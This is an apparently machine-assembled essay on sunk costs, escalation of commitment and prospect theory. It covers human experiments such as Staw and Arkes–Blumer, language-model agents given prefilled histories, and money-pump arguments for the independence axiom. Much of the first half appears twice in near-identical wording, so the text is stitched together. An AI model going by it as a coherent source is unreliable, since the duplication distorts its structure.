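# How prior gains, losses and commitments affect the choices of language-model agents, and what this means for money-pump arguments

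## How past outcomes affect choice, in people and in language models

History dependence is a tendency for past events to change people's or models' choices even when the options ahead are the same. Psychologists and economists have studied it in people for about fifty years, mostly with gambles and investments. For example, gamblers raise their bets to win back what they lost, and managers put new money into failing projects. Language models learned from text that people wrote, and companies now use them for multi-step work in which each decision follows a written record of earlier ones. Researchers have therefore begun to run the human experiments on models.

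A person with $100 can keep it or bet $30 of it on a fair coin flip, ending with $130 or $70. In one version of this decision, nothing happened beforehand. In the other, the person began the day with $130 and lost $30 an hour ago, and the loss is final. In both versions, each choice leads to the same final sums with the same probabilities.

If the answer changes between the versions, the options alone no longer predict the choice, and testing decisions one at a time becomes a poor guide to behaviour over a long run of them. Decision theorists also worry that an agent whose preferences change with its past might accept a series of trades, each attractive when offered, that leaves it worse off than if it had made none (a money pump). But a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the model might be imitating how people behave after losses or following a policy that makes sense over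 the whole sequence.

### Expected value, expected utility and reference points

A gamble is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected value is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes. For the coin flip, this is 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 70 = 100. Declining also gives 100, so an agent that cared only about expected value would be indifferent.

Expected utility is the same average taken over utilities, which are numbers for how much each sum is worth to the agent. Suppose utility is the square root of money, so that each extra dollar counts for a little less than the one before. The coin then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 11.40 + 0.5 × 8.37 = 9.88, and keeping the $100 has a utility of 10, so the agent declines. It declines in both versions because the calculation doesn't include the earlier loss. Agents must value gambles this way if their preferences meet a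 few conditions. The most disputed is the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

Under the rule, past outcomes can affect choice only by changing a person's wealth. Someone who has lost money is poorer and may reasonably take different risks. In the example, the person has $100 in both versions, so this effect is absent, but real experiments do not always keep wealth equal.

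Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose, treats outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point. Losses weigh more than equal gains, and each additional dollar matters less as a gain or loss grows. In a rough version, a gain of x is worth √x and a loss of x is worth −2√x. Suppose a person with $100 is offered a coin flip to win or lose $30. If the reference point is $100, the flip is worth 0.5 × 5.48 − 0.5 × 10.95 = −2.74 and declining is worth 0, so the person declines. If the reference point is instead the $130 the person had at the start of the day, declining locks in a $30 loss, worth −10.95. The flip gives an even chance of getting back to $130 (0) or being $60 down (−15.49), which averages −7.75, so the person accepts. Only the reference point differs between the two cases, and the theory does not fix it in advance.

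### The experiments on people

Much of the later work copies the design of Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). In a role-playing exercise, 240 business students dealt with a company whose income was falling. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get $10 million for development, while others read that someone else had made the choice. Five years later in the story, the chosen division had done either well or badly, and the students split a further $20 million between the two. They gave far more to a failing division when they had picked it themselves than when someone else had. Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for putting more into a failing course of action, especially one the decision-maker chose.

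Staw's 1976 result is less secure than its fame suggests. When Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave the scenario to 365 people in Polish, responsibility for the first decision made no detectable difference, and people put more money into the division that had done well. Their version left out a step in which Staw's responsible students briefly justified their choice in writing, which may have contributed to his result. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* page, part of an open catalogue of repeated studies, lists this attempt as failed and one from 2022 as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support. So a language model that doesn't escalate its commitment in Staw's scenario may be more like people than a comparison with the 1976 result would imply.

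Staw's students differed in who had made the decision, while *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) varied how much had already been spent. Arkes and Blumer defined the sunk-cost effect as a greater readiness to continue because of resources that have been spent and can't be recovered. In their best-known question, a student has paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, expects to enjoy Wisconsin more, and then learns that the trips fall on the same weekend and neither can be refunded. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan.

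Two other results in the same paper weaken that finding. Arkes and Blumer asked 181 more students the same question to see whether economics courses helped. The courses made no difference, but only 61 of the 181 chose the $100 Michigan trip. In another version, the student had won a free trip and so had sunk no money into either, yet 44 of 86 picked the $100 trip. Perhaps some students took a high price as a sign of a good trip, despite what the question told them about enjoyment.

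The theatre experiment is cleaner, since it used real customers. A ticket seller at Ohio University charged the first 60 buyers of season tickets either the full $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7, in random order. Arkes and Blumer dropped six buyers who had come as couples and received different discounts. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The discounts were random, so every group had the same plays to look forward to, and the $2 saving came to about six cents a week, too little to pay for other evenings out. The result fits a sunk-cost effect, but with only 54 people the evidence is weak.

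The largest gap came from a business story. An airline president has spent $10 million on a plane that radar cannot detect, and the project is 90 per cent complete when a competitor launches a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students asked whether the president should spend the last 10 per cent of the money to finish the plane, 41 said yes. When nothing had been spent and an employee proposed using $1 million on such a plane, 10 of 60 said yes. However, the stories differ in more than the money already spent. A project that is 90 per cent done is more likely to be completed than one an employee has just suggested, and students who read the first story put the plane's chance of financial success higher, at 41 per cent against 34. Researchers have since given questions of this kind to language models.

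Arkes and Blumer thought that people continue with things they have already invested in to avoid looking wasteful. They asked students to imagine two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5, of which they could eat only one. Of the 89 students, 66 had no preference, but 21 of the other 23 chose the $5 dinner.

In gambling experiments, Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson (1990, *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*) found that after a win, people took bets they would otherwise have refused, as though the winnings belonged to the casino. This is called the house-money effect. A prior loss often made people more cautious, except when a bet gave them a chance to break even. In the earlier example, a $30 stake may be more tempting than a $5 stake because only the $30 stake could win back the whole of the morning's loss.

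Some studies had found that people take more risk after losses, and others that they take less. Alex Imas (2016) reconciled these findings with the realization effect, which Walsh and Barkett (2026) describe in *Representation Without Control* before testing it on language models. People whose losses remained on paper took more risk, trying to win the money back (loss chasing). When the same loss was settled by transferring money between accounts, they took less. The usual explanation is that people keep a mental account for each venture. While the account is open, they judge outcomes against the amount they started with, $130 in the example, so a bet that could restore that sum looks good. Settling the loss closes the account and moves the reference point to $100. This explains why loss chasing stops, but it does not by itself explain why people become more cautious than they were at the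 start. Walsh and Barkett also cite support from casino records, and a replication for gains that held only when the gamble offered a small chance of a large prize.

### When a past cost is a good reason to continue

According to Heath (1995), one of the most basic principles of economics is to weigh future costs against future benefits and ignore what has already been spent. Arkes and Blumer accordingly call the sunk-cost effect a "robust judgment error". If one option will return $10 and another $6, having chosen the $6 option before is no reason to choose it again.

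In less simple cases, past spending is often evidence about whether to continue. McAfee and colleagues (2007), whose argument features in the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, consider a project that needs an unknown amount of money. The decision depends on the hazard, which is the chance that the next dollar finishes the job given that the earlier ones did not. Suppose a programmer is looking for a fault that must be in one of ten files. After nine fruitless searches, the tenth is certain to succeed, so the nine failures are an excellent reason to go on. If each attempt instead has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the tenth is no more likely to succeed than the first. If early failure suggests that the project cannot work at all, past spending is a reason to stop. The size of the past investment is irrelevant only when the hazard is constant. McAfee and colleagues add that a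 large loss can indicate a project with widely varying returns. The option to continue such a project may be worth more, because the owner can still abandon it if it goes badly.

Research on animal behaviour has tested this difference. Robert Trivers proposed in 1972 that parents favour older offspring because they have invested more in them. Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle replied in 1976 that parents do so because older offspring need less from then on. Maestripieri and Alleva (1991) tested the two explanations in mice by removing pups from some litters a few hours before exposing the mothers to a male intruder. Mothers with eight pups when the intruder arrived defended them harder than mothers with four, and mothers with four behaved alike whether they had been raising four or eight.

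Abandoning a project has drawbacks too. Switching takes time, and someone who overestimates new projects and always moves to the best-looking one never finishes any. Reputation can also matter. In an example from the same essay, the choice is between $10 plus the condemnation of one's group for disloyalty, and $6 without it, and the $6 may be the better deal. The British and French governments continued with the supersonic airliner Concorde after its commercial case had collapsed, partly because political and legal obligations made it hard for either to withdraw. Staying in may have been sensible for the officials involved, even if it was bad for taxpayers.

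I don't think these points fully explain the effect. They cannot account for the theatre season result, where ticket prices were set at random and so gave buyers no information about the plays.

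## How past outcomes affect choice, in people and in language models

History dependence is a tendency to choose differently between options because of what came before, even when the options' prospects are unchanged. Psychologists and economists have studied it in people for about fifty years, mostly with gambles and investments. For example, gamblers raise their bets to win back losses, and managers put new money into failing projects. Language models learned from text that people wrote, and companies now use them for tasks with many steps, where each decision follows a written record of earlier ones. Researchers have therefore begun to run the human experiments on models.

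Someone with $100 can bet $30 on a fair coin toss, ending with $130 or $70, or decline and keep the $100. In one version of this decision, nothing happened beforehand. In the other, the person began the day with $130 and lost $30 an hour ago, and that loss can't be undone. In both versions, each choice leads to the same sums with the same probabilities.

If the answer changes between the versions, the options alone no longer predict the choice, and testing decisions one at a time becomes a poor guide to behaviour over a long run of them. Decision theorists also worry that an agent whose preferences change with its past might fall into a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive at the time but together leave it worse off than if it had made none. A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, though. The model might be imitating how people behave after losses, or following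 a policy that makes sense over the whole sequence.

### Expected value, expected utility and reference points

A gamble is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected value is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes, which for the coin is 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 70 = 100. Declining also gives 100, so an agent that cared only about expected value would be indifferent.

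Expected utility is the same average taken over utilities, which are numbers for how much each sum is worth to the agent. Suppose utility is the square root of money, so that each extra dollar adds a little less than the last. The coin flip then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 11.40 + 0.5 × 8.37 = 9.88, while keeping the $100 has a utility of 10, so the agent declines. It declines in both versions because the calculation doesn't include the earlier loss. An agent will value gambles this way if its preferences meet a few conditions. One is the much-disputed independence axiom, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

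Under the rule, the past can still affect choices through wealth, since a person who has lost money is poorer and poorer people may reasonably take different risks. The example avoids this by leaving the person with $100 in both versions, but real experiments do not always keep wealth equal.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose, measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point. Losses weigh more than equal gains, and both count for less per dollar as they grow. In a rough version, a gain of x is worth √x and a loss of x is worth −2√x. With the reference point at $100, the coin flip for $30 is worth 0.5 × 5.48 − 0.5 × 10.95 = −2.74 and declining is worth 0, so the person declines. If the reference point is instead $130, the amount the person had at the start of the day, declining locks in a loss of $30, worth −10.95.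 The coin flip offers an even chance of getting back to $130 (0) or of being $60 down (−15.49), which averages −7.75, so the person takes the bet. Only the reference point has changed, and the theory does not fix it in advance.

### The experiments on people

Much of the later work copies the design of *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976). In a role-playing exercise, 240 business students dealt with a company whose income was falling. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get $10 million for development; others read that someone else had chosen. Five years later in the story, the chosen division had done either well or badly, and the students decided how to split a further $20 million between the two. They gave far more to a failing division when they had picked it themselves. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting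 more into a failing course of action, especially one the decision-maker chose.

Attempts to replicate the well-known 1976 result have had mixed success. When Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave the scenario to 365 people in Polish, responsibility for the first decision made no detectable difference, and people put more money into the division that had done well. Their study left out a step in which the responsible students in 1976 briefly justified their choice, which may partly explain the different result. FORRT's open catalogue of replications, on its page for *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists this attempt as failed and one from 2022 as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support. So a language model that declines to escalate in this scenario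 may be more like people than a comparison with the 1976 result would suggest.

The sunk-cost effect is a greater willingness to continue with something because of resources already spent that can't be recovered. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) varied how much had already been invested in a venture. In their ski question, a student has paid $100 for a trip to Michigan and $50 for a trip to Wisconsin, and expects to enjoy Wisconsin more. The student then discovers that both trips are on the same weekend and neither can be refunded. Of the 61 students asked, 33 chose Michigan.

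Other results in the same paper weaken that one. Arkes and Blumer put the question to 181 more students to see whether economics courses helped. The courses made no difference, but only 61 of the students chose Michigan. In another version, the student had won a free trip and paid for neither, and 44 of 86 still picked the $100 trip. Perhaps some students took a high price as a sign of a good trip, despite what the question told them about enjoyment.

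The theatre experiment is cleaner because it used real customers. A ticket seller at Ohio University charged the first 60 buyers of season tickets either the full $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7, in random order. The analysis excluded six buyers who had come as couples. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The discounts were random and every group had the same plays to look forward to. The $2 saving came to about six cents a week, too little to pay for other evenings out. With only 54 people, the evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that people use tickets more when they have paid more for them.

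The largest gap came from a business story. An airline president has spent $10 million on a plane that radar cannot detect. The project is 90 per cent complete when a competitor launches a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 said the president should spend the last 10 per cent. In a second version, nothing had been spent and an employee proposed using $1 million to develop such a plane. Only 10 of 60 agreed. But the stories differ in more than the money already spent, because a project that is 90 per cent complete also looks more likely to be finished than an employee's suggestion. Other students who read the first story put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 per cent, against 34 per cent among those who read the second.

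Arkes and Blumer thought that people continue with things they have invested in to avoid looking wasteful. They asked students to imagine having two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and being able to eat only one. Of the 89 students, 66 had no preference, but 21 of the other 23 chose the $5 dinner.

In gambling experiments, a loss does not always make people bolder. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson's *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990) compared choices after a prior win with choices after a prior loss. After a win, people were more willing to gamble, as though the winnings belonged to the casino, which is known as the house-money effect. A prior loss could make them more cautious, except when a bet offered a chance to break even. In the earlier example, a $30 stake could recover all of the morning's loss and a $5 stake could not, so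 the larger bet may be more tempting.

Alex Imas (2016) offered a way to reconcile studies in which losses increased risk-taking with studies in which losses reduced it. People took more risk while their losses remained on paper, trying to win the money back (loss chasing), and less risk once a transfer of money between accounts had settled the loss. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) describes this realization effect before testing it on language models. The explanation is that people keep a mental account for each venture. While the account is open, they compare outcomes with the amount they started with, $130 in the example, so a bet that could restore that sum looks good. Settling the loss closes the account and moves the reference point to $100. This explains why people stop chasing losses, but does not by itself explain why they would become more cautious than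 they were at the start. Walsh and Barkett also cite support from casino records, and a replication for gains that depended on the gamble offering a small chance of a large prize.

### When a past cost is a good reason to continue

People should weigh future costs against future benefits and ignore past costs, which Heath (1995) calls one of the most basic principles of economics. Arkes and Blumer call the sunk-cost effect, which violates this principle, "a robust judgment error". If one option will return $10 and another $6, having chosen the $6 option before is no reason to choose it again.

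In less simple cases, past spending is often evidence. McAfee and colleagues (2007), whose argument appears in the essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, consider a project that needs an unknown amount of money. Whether to continue depends on the hazard, the chance that the next dollar finishes the job given that the earlier ones did not. Suppose a programmer is looking for a fault that must be in one of ten files. After nine fruitless searches, the tenth is certain to succeed, so the nine failures are an excellent reason to continue. If each attempt instead has an independent one-in-ten chance, the tenth is no better than the first. If early failures suggest that the project cannot work at all, past spending is a reason to stop. The size of the past investment is irrelevant only when the hazard is constant. McAfee and colleagues add that a large loss can indicate a project with widely varying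 returns, and the option of continuing such a project may be worth more.

Research on animal parents has tested whether past investment itself affects behaviour. Trivers argued in 1972 that past investment in offspring governs how hard a parent works to keep them. Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that parents favour older offspring because those offspring need less further care. Maestripieri and Alleva (1991) tested the two explanations in mice by removing pups from some litters a few hours before a male intruder arrived. Mothers that had eight pups when the intruder arrived defended them harder than mothers that had four. Mothers with four behaved alike whether they had been raising four or eight.

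Abandoning a project has drawbacks too. Switching takes time, and someone who overestimates new projects and always moves to the best-looking one never finishes any. Reputation can also affect which option is better. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* recasts the simple choice as one between $10 with the condemnation of one's group for disloyalty and $6 without it, and the $6 may then be the better deal. The British and French governments continued with the supersonic airliner Concorde although it was a commercial disaster, and political and legal obligations made it hard for either to withdraw. Staying in may have been sensible for the officials involved even if it was bad for taxpayers.

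None of this explains the theatre season results, because ticket prices were set by chance and paying full price gave people no information about the plays. It is relevant to Staw's scenario and the unfinished plane, where past events do give information about the future. A fair test has to vary the history while holding constant anything that could be inferred from it.

### How a language model receives its past

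Losing $30 in the morning can affect a person's later choices through memory, mood and having less money. A language model has only its transcript, which is all the input it receives when it chooses and can include instructions, earlier turns, results from other software and its own past outputs. The model uses the transcript to compute a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the transcript and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Ordinary use does not change the model's internal numbers, which were set in training, so only the transcript remains when the answer ends.

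Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score s by the temperature T, so that option i has probability exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T). Suppose a model must answer the coin question with one of two tokens, and "decline" scores 2 while "bet" scores 1. At a temperature of 1 it bets 27 per cent of the time. At 0.5 it bets 12 per cent of the time, and near zero it almost never does. If adding a sentence about this morning's loss to the transcript narrows the gap between the scores from 1 to 0.5, the model bets 38 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. History dependence in a model is a shift of this kind in the probabilities, so experimenters have to ask the same question many times to detect it.

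In this report, an agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software carries out the model's outputs as actions and adds the results to the transcript. An action is usually a tool call, an output in a fixed format that makes the software do something, such as fetch a share price or place an order. The transcript often begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever set up the system.

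Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted Staw's experiment as text for OpenAI's o4-mini. In one condition, the model allocated the first $10 million itself and then read a reminder of its choice. In another, it read that a predecessor had made the allocation in 1967. Staw's students wrote their names on each page to reinforce their sense of responsibility. The model instead read that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgment. The study ran each combination of responsibility and outcome 500 times. In a different experiment, the system message cast the model as a finance executive who had championed one division for more than two decades, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay.

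Those decades never took place, and the experimenter can write in whatever past the experiment needs. Steps that an experimenter writes into the transcript, but that the model never took, are called a prefilled history. The experimenter can also delete the lines about the loss, so that the model faces the coin with no history at all. No one can do this for a person who remembers the morning. The exception is a system with a memory store, a file or database where software saves notes from earlier sessions to copy into later transcripts. In such a system, a loss from last week can reappear in the transcript, in whatever words the note used.

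## The money-pump argument for the independence axiom and what it assumes about the past

A well-known challenge to the independence axiom uses four gambles:

- A pays $3,000 for certain.
- B gives an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and otherwise nothing.
- C gives a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and otherwise nothing.
- D gives a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and otherwise nothing.

Many people prefer A to B and also prefer D to C. Kahneman and Tversky found this in 1979 with the same numbers. Economists call it the common ratio effect, because the chances of winning in C and D are a quarter of those in A and B.

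Preferring both A to B and D to C violates the independence axiom. C is a 25 per cent chance of A and otherwise nothing. D is a 25 per cent chance of B and otherwise nothing, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The axiom therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. No assignment of utilities can produce both preferences either. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B means that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). Preferring D to C means that 0.2 × u(4,000) is greater than 0.25 × u(3,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) greater than u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality.

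Nothing is obviously wrong with these preferences. Giving up a certain $3,000 may feel much worse than giving up a 25 per cent chance of it. The money-pump argument is meant to show that an agent who has them will pay money and get nothing in return.

### How the pump works

Suppose the agent holds C but prefers D by more than $10. A trader offers to swap C for D at a price of $10, and the agent pays. The trader then plays out D in two stages. In the first, the agent has a 25 per cent chance of getting B and otherwise gets nothing. If it gets B, the trader offers to swap B for A for another $10, and the agent pays again.

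The agent now has $2,980. If the event does not occur, it has lost $10. If it had kept C and let the same event decide the result, it would have had $3,000 or nothing. The agent is therefore $20 worse off if the event occurs and $10 worse off if it does not, and the trader makes $12.50 on average without taking any risk.

Four premises about the agent make this work:

- Separability. After the 25 per cent event, the agent chooses between A and B as it would if nothing had come before. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, define this for decision trees, which are diagrams of choices and chance events in the order in which they occur. At any choice point, or node, the agent picks what it would pick if the rest of the tree had never existed.
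- Reduction. The agent treats a 25 per cent chance of B as the same thing as D.
- No foresight. When the agent pays for D, it ignores the fact that it will later pay to swap B for A.
- Constant preferences. It prefers A to B and D to C throughout.

The prices also have to be small enough for the agent to accept. Gustafsson's version of this condition is that anyone who prefers one thing to another must be willing to give up something, however little, to get the one they prefer.

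Critics of the argument have described agents that have the same two preferences but are not money-pumped. The table compares them with the agent that is.

| Agent | Pays $10 to swap C for D? | What it does after the 25 per cent event | Possible results | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes each offer on its own | Yes | Pays $10 to swap B for A | $2,980 or −$10 | None |
| Foresees its later choice | No | Collects $3,000 | $3,000 or $0 | No foresight |
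| Sticks to its plan | Yes | Keeps B | $3,990 or −$10 | Separability |
| Counts the risks it has already borne | Yes | Keeps B | $3,990 or −$10 | Separability |

### An agent that foresees its later choice

An agent can work backwards from the last choice to the first. It knows that if it holds B, it will pay $10 for A. Paying for D would therefore give it a 25 per cent chance of $2,980 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $10, which is C minus the fees. So it keeps C, and the trader earns nothing.

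In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of such arguments, Johan Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the simple pumps. He also thinks that a pump proves little if the trader knows something the agent does not, since anyone can lose money to a better-informed person. In his own pumps, the agent knows every offer in advance and reasons backwards.

His pump for independence begins with the agent holding D, which the trader will again play out in two stages. The trader announces that if the 25 per cent event occurs, the agent may swap B for A at no charge. The agent can pay $10 now to prevent that offer. It knows that it would accept the free swap, which would turn D into C. It prefers D minus $10 to C, so it pays, and ends with $3,990 or a loss of $10. If it had refused both to pay and to swap, it would have had $4,000 or nothing.

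In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that an agent reasoning backwards may have to predict what it would do at a node that it can reach only by acting irrationally, and that there is little reason to expect rational behaviour from then on. They deal with this by designing pumps in which, at every node, backward reasoning recommends an option that ends the decision problem. The pump that starts with D has this form. If it were rational to refuse to pay the $10, the agent could reach the later choice without having made a mistake, and could count on itself to choose A there. But refusing would then amount to taking C, which is worse than paying to keep D, so refusing is not rational.

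Exploiting the best-known violation of independence, which Maurice Allais published in 1953, takes a longer money pump. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. These preferences don't settle which of the smaller gambles inside them people prefer, $1 million for certain or a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, so the trader can't count on them to swap one for the other.

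Gustafsson instead gives the agent a coin toss between the two gambles it likes less, the 11 per cent chance of $1 million and the gamble with three outcomes. After the toss, the agent will pay, say, $20 to swap whichever one it got for the one it prefers. Before the toss, it has a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, a 5 per cent chance of $5 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing, whether or not it will swap. The agent foresees that it will spend $20 without improving its chances, so it pays $10 to have the trader withdraw the offers. It could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

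The obvious way for an agent with Allais's preferences to avoid a money pump is to refuse every offer. Gustafsson's pumps depend on separability to rule this out. Under separability, how the agent reached the later node doesn't affect what it does there, so it knows that it will accept the later swap.

### An agent that sticks to its plan

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book on rationality and dynamic choice. A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start and then carries out the one it chose. In the original pump, it can keep C, swap C for D and then keep B if the 25 per cent event occurs, or make both swaps. It prefers the second plan, which amounts to D minus $10, so it pays the trader once and turns down the offer of A if the event occurs. In the pump that starts with D, it refuses both offers and pays nothing.

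Gustafsson considers several reasons why the agent should keep B when it prefers A and could have it for $10, and rejects all of them.

One answer is that the plan was worth adopting because the agent preferred D to C and could get D by keeping B. Gustafsson replies that this reason no longer applies once the agent holds B, because C is no longer an option. The agent can now keep B or pay $10 for a certain $3,000, and it prefers to pay.

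Perhaps adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it now prefers B. This denies the premise of constant preferences. Gustafsson takes it as support for his side, since an agent that has to change its preferences to avoid losing money seems to have had faulty preferences to begin with. He applies the same reasoning to the experimental finding by Arkes and colleagues (2016) that people don't let others pump them repeatedly. He thinks people who revise their preferences to stop the losses have learned the lesson of the argument.

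Gustafsson also rejects the reply that an agent cannot abandon a plan once it has adopted it, because he thinks people with plans can still depart from them. If an agent can bind itself, the decision tree should show binding as an extra option at the start, and the trader can then make that option too expensive.

The hardest answer to dismiss is that the agent cares about keeping to plans. On this view, its choice at the later node is between A after abandoning a plan and B after keeping one, and it may prefer the second. Gustafsson asks why it should care about a decision it made earlier for reasons that no longer apply, and he compares the lost opportunity to a sunk cost. But he grants that he is restricting what a rational agent may care about, which decision theory usually leaves to the agent. Without such a restriction, any agent that violates independence can describe its options so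 that no money pump applies to it.

These objections concern whether the agent has a good reason to keep B. An agent that does keep it still ends up with the gamble it wanted at the start, minus $10, and the trader can't get the second payment. Gustafsson says explicitly that he is defending an argument about rationality, not a method of taking money from people.

The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the usual assumptions are very unrealistic. "Memoryless" isn't quite right for Gustafsson's agent, which may remember every offer it has had, but whose memories are assumed not to affect which option it prefers. Whether this assumption holds for a language model is an empirical question, because the model's earlier choices are part of the transcript it receives as input.

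### An agent that counts the risks it has already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends a different agent that also keeps B but doesn't need to have made a plan. When it reaches the choice between A and B, it looks back over the whole tree and works out each option's chances from the start. Seen from there, keeping B amounts to a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 (D), and taking A amounts to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 (C). The agent prefers D to C, so it keeps B.

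Machina's reason is that the 75 per cent risk of getting nothing is still relevant after the agent has survived it. The agent bore that risk, and for someone who doesn't follow expected utility, the value of one part of a gamble can depend on the other parts.

He gives the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it but would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss. If the mother now ignored the toss, she would be back where she started and would want to toss again. It seems sensible for her to give Abigail the treat because of a toss that is already over.

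Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. Once the outcomes include this difference, the mother's choice doesn't depend on the past in any way that separability forbids. This works well for the mother, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for the agent with B, which is only interested in money. Either the agent cares about the risk it has borne, and separability doesn't apply, or it has no evident reason to keep B.

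An agent that takes past risks into account also has to decide how far back to look. If it survived a 75 per cent risk this morning, it presumably survived others last year, and counting them all could change its choice again. Machina's procedure gives a definite answer in a diagram because the tree has a first node, but in ordinary life it's hard to say where the tree begins.

Hill (2020) takes a different approach to cases in which the probabilities are unknown. In his view, the standard treatments wrongly formalise dynamic consistency, the requirement that one's choice at each node match the plan one made at the start. He thinks a better formalisation removes the conflict between dynamic consistency and theories other than expected utility.

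### Which premise people violate

If the pump relies on several premises, an experiment can try to find out which one fails in practice. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, did this by breaking independence into four principles about choices over time. With the gambles above, the steps from the choice between A and B to the choice between C and D run as follows:

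1. A person chooses between A and B, with nothing before the choice.
2. The person first faces a 75 per cent risk of getting nothing, and chooses between A and B only after surviving it. Under separability, the choice is the same as in step 1.
3. The person faces the same risk but has to commit to A or B before learning whether they have survived. Under timing independence, the choice is the same as in step 2.
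4. The person sees the two commitments described as lotteries with two stages, and chooses one. The choice should not depend on this change in description.
5. The person chooses between C and D. Under reduction, the choice is the same as in step 4.

Anyone who picks A at the top and D at the bottom must switch somewhere in between. In an experiment with real payments, people violated timing independence by choosing one way when they had to commit beforehand and another way when they could wait. A trader needs this pattern to run a money pump, because people who plan on B and then want A will pay to change their minds.

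Separability did better in that study and in two later ones, which surprised some researchers because it is the premise that Machina gives up. Cubitt and colleagues therefore tested it on its own in 2010. Everyone who reached the choice chose between £8 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of £14. One group went straight to the choice. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, six of which ended the experiment with no reward. A third group had to pick six of the eight squares, one after another, without picking the one losing square. The second and third groups each had a 25 per cent chance of reaching the choice.

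If people look back as Machina's agent does, those who survived the squares should gamble more than those who had no squares to pick, and by the same amount whether they picked one or six. But people who have just been lucky may not want to push their luck, in which case the survivors would gamble less, perhaps least after six successful picks. The experiment found no evidence of a difference in either direction.

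The design was unusually careful: each person made only one choice for real money, because paying for one choice out of several at random would add another chance event to the tree. The experiment found no effect, but it could have missed a small one. Everyone who reached the choice had also been lucky, so the experiment didn't test how people choose after losing money, which is the situation the evidence for loss chasing comes from.

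*When Allais meets Ulysses* gave the same people several versions of such problems and found that the size of the probabilities has an important effect on whether they treat a two-stage gamble as equivalent to its one-stage version. Some of the common ratio effect may therefore come from violations of the reduction premise. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) studied gambles with unknown probabilities and found that people who disliked the uncertainty more often ignored what could no longer happen than kept to their original plan. This evidence suggests that people who violate independence tend to be more like the agent that loses $20 than like Machina's agent or McClennen's.

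### Hammond's argument without a trader

In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond derived the independence axiom without a trader, from conditions on behaviour in decision trees. Grilo (2026), a post with the same title, presents a plain-language summary of the paper. A language model wrote the summary, and Hammond called it very good.

Hammond assumes that the agent has one rule that covers every finite decision tree. At any node, the rule recommends what it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. Hammond calls this condition consistency, and Cubitt and colleagues call it separability. Finally, he assumes that only consequences matter, so if two trees make the same consequences achievable, the agent must end up with the same consequences in both, whatever their shape.

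In one tree, the agent chooses directly between C, a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, and D, a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. In another, the 25 per cent event comes first, and if it occurs the agent chooses between A and B. An agent that prefers A to B when that is the only choice must also choose A after the event, which gives it C in the tree as a whole. Because the achievable results are the same in both trees, it must also choose C over D when it faces them directly. Hammond derives expected utility by further assuming that small changes in probability don't make an acceptable option unacceptable.

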